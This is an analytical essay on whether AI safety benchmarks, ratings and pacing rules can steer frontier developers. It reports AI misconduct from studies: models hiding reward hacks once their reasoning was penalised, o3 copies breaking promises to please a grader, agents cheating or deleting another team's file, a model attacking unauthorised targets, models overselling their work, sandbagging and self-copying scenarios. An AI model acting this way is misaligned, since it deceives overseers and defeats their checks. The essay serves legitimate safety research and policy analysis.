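Results from BBQ, a popular bias test, have misled people before. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ambiguous half of its questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, while scores on the unambiguous half had a correlation of 0.77. BBQ's makers had included the unambiguous half only for comparison, but Google DeepMind presented results on it as a safety measure. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. For example, one question says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model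 that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

The same difficulty affects tests of agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions safe or unsafe, it came last at recognising harmless behaviour, calling about 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's main score also doesn't separate refusing a harmful task from attempting it and failing, so an incompetent agent can look safe.

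R-Judge's headline score, F1, depends on the share of unsafe records a model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models on R-Judge, and a buyer relying on F1 would have preferred that program to five of them, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

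Some measures did agree. AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A buyer could reasonably use either to judge that, but not to judge safety in general.

### How hard is it to improve a measured failure?

Developers seem able to reduce a failure quickly once they have a decent measure of it. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has helped, because companies that want to release models need tools for making them behave. His main example is Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model puts another through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, and a third model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment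 work at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning one that researchers can raise step by step.

Rinehart reports that misalignment scores on Petri fell substantially during 2025, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress while xAI was "a different story". This shows that companies can improve on this kind of measure, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, since a company also needs obedient models for its own use.

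OpenAI made an even quicker improvement after the Hugging Face break-in. It built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. In the September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so a customer comparing Astra with a rival's model would want someone else to run it on both.

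The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results.

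The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a benchmark from 60% to 80% therefore scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the scores and taking the cube root, so a method that left one benchmark unchanged scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

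For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Buyers therefore have good reason to look at several tests, because a company competing on a single score may improve that score and little else.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there was one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

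The method may work on commercial models too. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

Cheap fixes make a flipped metric more practical. If a company can reduce a failure in a few days without losing much capability, customers don't have to offer much to make it worthwhile. (The agents did cheat in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping for a luckier score.)

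### Safety work without a score

All of this depends on having a benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces one for deciding what research to do, a part of safety research that had none. Experienced researchers rated AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the raters were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

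The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 percentage points, when random guessing would get 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%, but this was after a lot of filtering. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was 53%.

If experienced researchers often disagree about which safety work is promising, customers are unlikely to be able to reward the company that does it best. Competition would then favour work on failures that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

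### The race to the top

Companies can also compete on safety without a numerical score. Dario Amodei has long argued that one careful company can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that Anthropic's risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

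His most specific claim is that hiring can spread responsible practices. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It would also meet one of the conditions for a useful score, because the companies badly want the people acting on it. But this is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and in it he doesn't name any practice that spread this way.

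Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei accepts that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic has to lead.

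I think the answer depends on how much faster the field moves because Anthropic is in front and how much influence Anthropic would lose if it were in second place, and nobody has measured either well.

 

Mowshowitz also doubts that the reasons recruits give are reliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. The rival company may then overestimate how much that practice matters.

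Recruits also see only part of what a company does. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that pressure works best when it comes from people who understand the risks and can check what the company does, such as valued employees who might quit. Such people can ask for the measures that reduce risk most for what the company has to give up. When the pressure comes from the public, regulators or poorly informed staff, the company has reason to do whatever satisfies them, even if that does little to reduce risk.

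### When helping the safer company backfires

Suppose that customers and recruits do favour the safer company. It seems obvious that this should reduce the overall risk, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that it can increase it. In their economic model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. If nobody causes a disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If somebody does, every developer pays a cost. In the basic version, a developer expects to get

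σq − (1 − σ)d − c

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning, d is what a disaster would cost it and c is what it spends on computing power.

The researchers then calculated how everyone would respond if one developer got cheaper computing power. Suppose this developer takes more care than its rival because it thinks a disaster would be worse. The subsidy helps it pull ahead, and the rival cuts spending on safety to keep up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for this, because it can't make its rival's models any safer.

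Suppose, for example, that the careful company has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. If the subsidy raises the careful company's chance to 96% but the rival cuts corners in response and its chance falls to 85%, the combined chance falls to about 82%. Subsidising the less careful company instead can be safer, because it relieves the pressure on that company to cut corners.

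The result depends partly on the size of the subsidy and how much the developers differ. A large enough subsidy makes everyone safer in the model, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to concentrate on safety. That stops being strictly true if developers also value getting advanced AI sooner for its own sake, as real ones seem to. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is also better to help a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival. This assumes that taking safety seriously means believing it is hard to achieve. Problems arise when the differences between developers are small. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the patterns aren't proven to hold in general.

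A reputation for safety resembles this subsidy if it only brings one company more money and talent. A flipped metric is somewhat different because the rival can win customers back by becoming safer too, whereas the model's subsidy does not depend on becoming safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that developers get only if they commit to a level of safety, which would work more like a good safety score.

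### What have public ratings changed?

The best-known attempt to score whole companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. They relied on public material and a survey of the companies, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

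eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a C− for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very powerful AI.

The grades have risen since the first edition in 2024, when Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. But the list of companies has changed and the grading involves a lot of judgement, so this is weak evidence that companies became safer. They may also have become better at publishing the documents that reviewers look for.

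*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after little initial interest. Five of nine companies took part in 2026, but Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had done so for the previous edition, so participation had stopped growing. Companies also give up much less by answering a survey than by delaying a model.

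Companies moved the other way on a more demanding commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. These are also the four highest-ranked companies, so the incentive to earn a good grade wasn't enough to keep them to those pledges.

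Companies also dispute what the Index measures. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky in itself for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. The reviewers include prominent critics of the industry, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their grades may still be right, but a buyer who is less worried about catastrophe might weigh the same facts differently.

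### Pay, purchasing and insurance

A rating would matter more if money depended on it. A board could tie executives' bonuses to safety results, or a government department could refuse to buy models that fail a particular test. Both would give a company a reason to raise its score, but both depend on the score measuring safety well. A bonus for having few safety incidents also rewards managers for not reporting them, so a board would do better to reward something outsiders can check, such as passing an independent test.

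Purchasing rules usefully let each buyer choose tests suited to its own use. A hospital could test whether a model invents drug doses, and a bank could test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. If many buyers used the same few tests, developers could compare the cost of passing them with the sales they would lose by failing.

An insurer that covers the damage a model causes would charge a careless developer more. It would lose money if it misjudged the risk, so it would have a stronger reason than a reviewer to measure that risk accurately. But it would only consider losses that somebody could make it pay for, which excludes many of the diffuse or hard-to-trace harms that companies already have little reason to prevent. The worst disasters could also cost more than any insurer has.

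## Do safety scores still mean anything once developers optimise for them?

Ratings, purchasing rules and insurance premiums give a company reasons to raise its scores. The main objection to flipped metrics, based on Goodhart's law, is that a score may go up while the company's models stay as dangerous as before. This can happen because a model learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly, because the developer keeps picking the versions that do best on the test, or because the test doesn't measure the behaviour that matters.

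### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that gives the right output only for the tested inputs.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training, talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),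 in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. So the 61% drop happened mostly because the model wrote less about its hacks, not because it hacked less or admitted to 61% fewer of them.

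The model was rewarded for finishing the task, even by a shortcut, and penalised for mentioning the shortcut, so it scored best by taking the shortcut silently. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

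Customers can make the same mistake with companies. If they avoid whichever developer discloses the most incidents, they punish disclosure along with the incidents. When scoring a model, one fix is to deduct more points for a hack the model hid than for one it admitted. But this works only if the grader catches enough of the hidden hacks. If it catches one in five, the penalty for a hidden hack has to be more than five times the penalty for an admitted one, or the model can still lose fewer points on average by hiding its hacks.

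### Models that follow the grader

The Google run shows a model changing what it reported. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for a broader tendency. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

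The researchers therefore had to create cases where the grader's preferences differed from the developer's. They wrote descriptions of what OpenAI's grader supposedly favoured, and of what users or OpenAI's leaders preferred. An AI model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which, say, the grader favoured double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies did the same coding tasks. If each copy used the quotation marks that the grader favoured in its training documents, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

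The researchers used training, not the prompt, to give the model its belief about what the grader wants, because a capable model that read this in a prompt might suspect a test and try to give the testers the result they wanted. They also always described two parties who disagreed, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

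They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicts between users, leaders and a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the copies' preferences changed much less over the run.

Another test measured honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

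| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy of o3 | 87% | 9% |

This is partly good news for flipped metrics, because changing the metric changed the behaviour a lot. The late copy broke its promise almost 87% of the time before it read any documents, but kept its word in nine cases out of ten once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. However, the honesty depended on that belief, so a good result on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how this model behaves when it thinks nobody is scoring it, or when the grader is easy to fool.

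Bad behaviour is also harder to train away in a reward-seeking model. Højmark and colleagues worry that if such a model is penalised for misbehaving, it may learn only that graders dislike the behaviour in that setting. If it always guesses correctly what the grader wants, it is never penalised, so training has nothing to correct.

It is unclear how common this is. The o3 copies had no safety training, nearly all the tests involved coding, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

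*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposes a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training. If it spends them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only there can be rewarded 1,000 times. If it spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each narrow trick can be rewarded only 10 times, but working out what the grader scores highly can still be rewarded in every round.

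If van der Weij and colleagues are right, variety could strengthen the habit of looking for the grader, even though it is the usual remedy for gaming a test and worked for the AI agents at Anthropic described earlier. But sincerely doing what the developer intends also works across many kinds of task, at least where the graders are good, so variety should strengthen that habit too. We can't tell from the prediction alone which habit would prevail.

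### Choosing versions by their scores

A score can mislead even if the model never reasons about graders. Developers train many versions of a model, try many training methods, and keep those that do well on their tests. This selects models that happen to suit the test as well as models that are safer.

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model whose true safety typically varies by 10 points, and its test adds an unrelated error of about the same size. (The numbers are invented, and both the variation and the error are standard deviations of normal distributions.) On average, the version with the best score will score about 26 points above the mean but be only about 13 points safer than the mean. The company was right to pick that version, but a customer who trusts the published score will think the improvement is twice as big as it is. A less accurate test would exaggerate the improvement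 even more.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what this may look like in practice. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work on long, difficult tasks and skipped the hard parts without saying so. Anthropic's system cards had led the author to expect much better. The post gives several possible reasons, including the author's unusual way of using the models, commercial incentives to understate problems, and Anthropic "overfitting to their metrics", which means fitting the tests so closely that the results no longer hold elsewhere.

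The author also thinks models are improving faster at producing work that looks good than at producing work that is good, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one heavy user's experience of two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the author gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year. But the author expected similar problems to persist in tasks where even human experts disagree about what a good result is, which are also the tasks for which nobody has a good safety score.

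A more worrying possibility in the same post is that selection can favour the wrong kind of model. If a company keeps the training methods whose models behave well in its tests and in everyday use, it will keep those that produce sincere models, but also any that produce models which behave well only where the company checks.

### Asking a model what it would do

Some tests would fail to measure safety even if nobody optimised for them. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do or which action is right. One such test asks the model to imagine being a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. They argue that these tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure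 what people take them to measure.

They mainly object to using the answers to predict how an AI agent will act. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that it is about to be replaced and could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would see a mass of office chat, emails and files, with the news about the replacement somewhere in the middle. Nobody would list its options or point out that it was facing a moral choice. It would also act over many steps and see the results of each one, whereas the questionnaire usually ends after one answer.

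The questionnaire also works only if a model can predict its own behaviour and reports it accurately. People aren't especially good at this, and psychologists check personality questionnaires against what people do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires might still turn out to predict agents' behaviour. But until someone shows that they do, a customer shouldn't pay extra for a good result. Optimising for the questionnaire would make the results less reliable, since it's easy to train a model to give the approved answer about babysitting.

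The criticism covers ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, two of the benchmarks in the safetywashing study described earlier. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, so it seemed a good candidate for a new incentive. If results from its text adventures don't predict how agents behave, rewarding developers for better scores would achieve little.

Other tests arrive too late to inform a model's release. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which matters a lot if people rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

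### Publish the evidence, not just the score

The measurement problem is worst for the most serious risk, which is that people lose control of AI systems altogether. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to game the benchmarks. Estimates can also go out of date quickly, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce much more capable systems.

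Cotra works at METR, an organisation that investigates AI models and companies from the outside. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, since most of the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators come up with hypotheses about the risks, test them in many different ways, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. That would have three benefits:

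- Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons.
- Scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but stand to gain much less than employees do from going fast.
- Readers could judge the investigators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough one from a friendly one.

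This would make any single score less influential, because a reader who can see what a model did in each test doesn't have to trust the average. But companies will want to remove trade secrets, and METR itself published its methods but not its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Detailed evidence also takes time and expertise to read, so most customers would still rely on a summary. And Cotra's employer does the kind of work she recommends, although her third benefit would expose that work to criticism too.

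### Tests the developer hasn't seen

A held-out test is one the developer didn't use in training or in choosing between versions. In the invented example with 20 versions, a new test whose errors were unrelated to the first test's would on average show the true gain of 13 points instead of 26.

Researchers have tried this, and their fairly encouraging results show that optimising a safety measure can produce gains that go beyond it. The gains that Anthropic's AI agents made on ten failures held up on such tests. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found improvements on several alignment benchmarks. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on kinds of scenario left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. Results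 with other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

An outside grader can keep its questions secret permanently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using. Rates also vary between models from the same company, and Gray Swan gives Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%. Customers can use these figures more safely than a company's tests of its own model. But the figures don't show how much the secrecy matters, which would require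 comparing them with the same models' results on public questions.

Keeping test questions secret is also a poor defence against reward-seeking, because a model can recognise a test by its general look and behave well on it without having seen the questions. Held-out tests therefore work better against overfitting by developers than against models that look for signs that they are being graded.

### Measuring without training on the measure

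Google cites its accidental penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. If the model gains nothing by hiding a hack, its reasoning is more likely to remain useful evidence. The comparison run supports this policy, since the amount of talk about hacking held steady without the pressure, but it was a single small comparison.

The policy makes misbehaviour harder to fix, because a developer who finds it in the reasoning can't simply train against it there and has to find and fix the cause. Selecting between versions of a model can also bring the pressure back. If a company throws away every version whose reasoning mentions hacking, it will gradually favour versions that don't mention it.

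This reply also conflicts with the idea of a flipped metric, which is to make developers care about a score. The more sales depend on the score, the harder it is to keep a company from training on it. A workable compromise might be to reward companies for some measures and use others only as checks. If the rewarded scores improve and the checks don't, the improvement probably isn't real.

### Rewarding honest reports

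In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask whether the right rewards could make an AI system report honestly on itself. Their work is purely theoretical, and they describe it as preliminary. They assume that a model can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can solve hard problems can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that can't solve them can't pass.

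In the simplest example, the human's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the AI's is −(a − θ − b)², where a is the action the AI takes, θ is the right action and b is the AI's bias. If a company needs 5 tonnes of steel and the AI has a bias of 2, the AI's payoff is highest when it orders 7 tonnes, which lowers the company's payoff from 0 to −4. The company knows neither the bias nor what the AI is capable of, but it can test the AI before deciding which actions to permit.

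If more capable models are less biased, the company wants to give the best performers more freedom, so a capable model loses by sandbagging, or failing on purpose. A weaker, more biased model would like that freedom too but can't pass the test. Bergemann and colleagues show that the company then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable models are instead more biased, the company would want to restrict the best performers, and they would gain by sandbagging. Testing is then futile, and the company can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

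The theory offers another option when there are several AI agents. The designer can score each agent on how well its report predicts the others' reports, using a rule under which an agent scores best by reporting honestly. If the agents have suitably different beliefs about each other, the designer can in principle get any behaviour they are capable of. But this assumes that rewards use up no resources and can be as large as necessary, and that the agents reason in a sophisticated way about each other. The economists treat this result as a benchmark for what is possible.

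The single-agent result depends on whether bias falls as capability rises, and the evidence is mixed. The safetywashing study found that some safety benchmark scores improve with capability and others get worse, though none of these benchmarks measures bias in the economists' sense. The o3 results suggest that bias rises, since the later copies, which had more capability training, sided more with the grader against the people they were supposed to serve.

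## What would a partial pacing regime slow down, and what would it leave alone?

Some pacing rules, unlike a flipped metric, don't depend on measuring safety or truthfulness. They restrict something easier to observe, such as how much computing power a company uses for research. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides pacing rules into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Speed limits cap the rate of progress. Safety gates delay development or release until a company meets a safety standard.

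| | What it restricts | What stays free | Simplest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Computing power spent on improving AI | Selling existing models | Get another company to do the research |
| Speed limit | Using new models to build the next ones | Selling new models, and research with older ones | Call the research something else |
| Safety gate | Training or using models that are too risky | Anything the assessors judge safe enough | Persuade the assessors |

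Under the first two types, a government wouldn't have to define a safe model. It could slow development just to give security teams and lawmakers time to catch up. Leicht thinks this might even appeal to people who want a lightly regulated industry. Politicians frightened by AI progress may shut down a lab or ban new models if nobody has prepared a careful plan.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew up a list of possible rules in August 2026, soon after the employees' statement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has four options:

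1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research.
3. A limit on how capable, or how new, a model can be if a company uses it for AI research.
4. A ceiling on the risk that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors.

The group would start with the simplest option and move to harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both. It sees the pause as a stopgap, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Even then, a company could generate training data before the pause for later use, and its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The group put the list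 together in about a week and says it is less polished than its earlier work.

### Input limits

A frontier company divides its computing power mainly between R&D compute (experiments, training and AI agents that improve AI) and external inference (running finished models for customers). Under the second option, it might have to use at least 70% for external inference and at least 25% for openly published safety research. It could also donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. At most 5% would be left for everything else, including training new models.

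Suppose a company now spends 60% of its computing power on R&D to make its models more capable. Cutting that share to 5% would be a twelvefold reduction. But the AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, and models this as another 5% for capability work. On that assumption, the share would effectively fall to 10%, a sixfold reduction.

These limits are shares of total compute, so the amount of R&D compute can still grow. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 5% of it would match today's 60% after about three and a half years. But the company would have to add 20 chips to get one more for capability research, and find customers or safety projects for the other 19.

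A company under this rule can't get ahead by moving more of its chips into research. Its best choice is to save its small research share for the most promising experiments and use most of the rest to compete for customers. It also loses less by holding back, because its rivals face the same limits. Some companies would mind the limits less than others. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more computing power from R&D to inference, and Leicht remarks that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

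The safety share has to be public because safety research is hard to tell from capability research. The company knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does, and many projects mix the two kinds of research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Having to publish the work gives the company a reason not to abuse the rule. If it uses the safety share for capability research, it pays for all the computing power and then has to give the results to its competitors. An auditor mostly has to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

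Companies won't want to use their best code and algorithms in experiments they have to publish, so the safety research may be less relevant to the models they sell. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies could withhold some details with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advances were published. If this produced useful safety research, the minimum could rise to 25%.

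The group isn't sure this is the best arrangement. It thinks a competitive alternative is to let auditors judge the safety research in private and estimate how much it would help the company's main models.

A newer version of the input limit does require someone to decide which R&D counts as improving capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes directly capping the share of computing power used for such R&D, with 15% as one example, and having companies publish how they divide their computing power. In the paper's sample disclosure, a hypothetical company uses 64% for capability R&D and 19% for customers. A 15% cap would cut that company's capability R&D by about three quarters.

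Larsen and Dean count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This should stop a company from relabelling a mixed project as safety work, but it could discourage useful safety research that happens to make models more capable. They concede that the line is hard to define, with many edge cases, and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

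The simplest way around either version is to move research outside the company. A developer could pay another firm to generate training data with AI. It could also train on its customers' conversations, so that the computing power it spends on customers helps to build its next model. The AI Futures Project would ban both. On the website for the later proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that using outside computing power and misclassifying capability work can both happen without explicit deception. If a project could be classified either way, a team that needs more chips will be tempted to choose the classification that gets it more.

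Both proposals take computing power away from capability research and give much of it to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research. Taking it from there gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but people are exposed to the risks at each capability level for longer and wait longer for better services. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

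The best source of computing power for safety research depends on how much better customers' services would be once the period of rapid progress ended. If they would be much better, customers would lose a lot from delay, so the computing power should come from what they use now. If the gain is smaller, some should come from capability research too. In one version of the model, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and taking computing power from customers early on lowers that risk to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

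This is a real challenge to the 70% minimum, which would protect the same computing power that Gan would use. But the percentages depend on assumptions about how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody knows well. The regulator in the model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, while the AI Futures Project wants delay partly to give the rest of society more time to respond.

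### Speed limits

The leading proposal for a speed limit is a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to speed up its own AI research. It works like this:

1. A company finishes training a model.
2. It can test the model and sell it to customers straight away.
3. Its researchers keep working on the next model, but only with help from older models.
4. When the waiting period ends, they can use the new one too.

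Amodei supports a version of this in his November essay. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps with routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which it has done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. He sees the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line somewhere in between.

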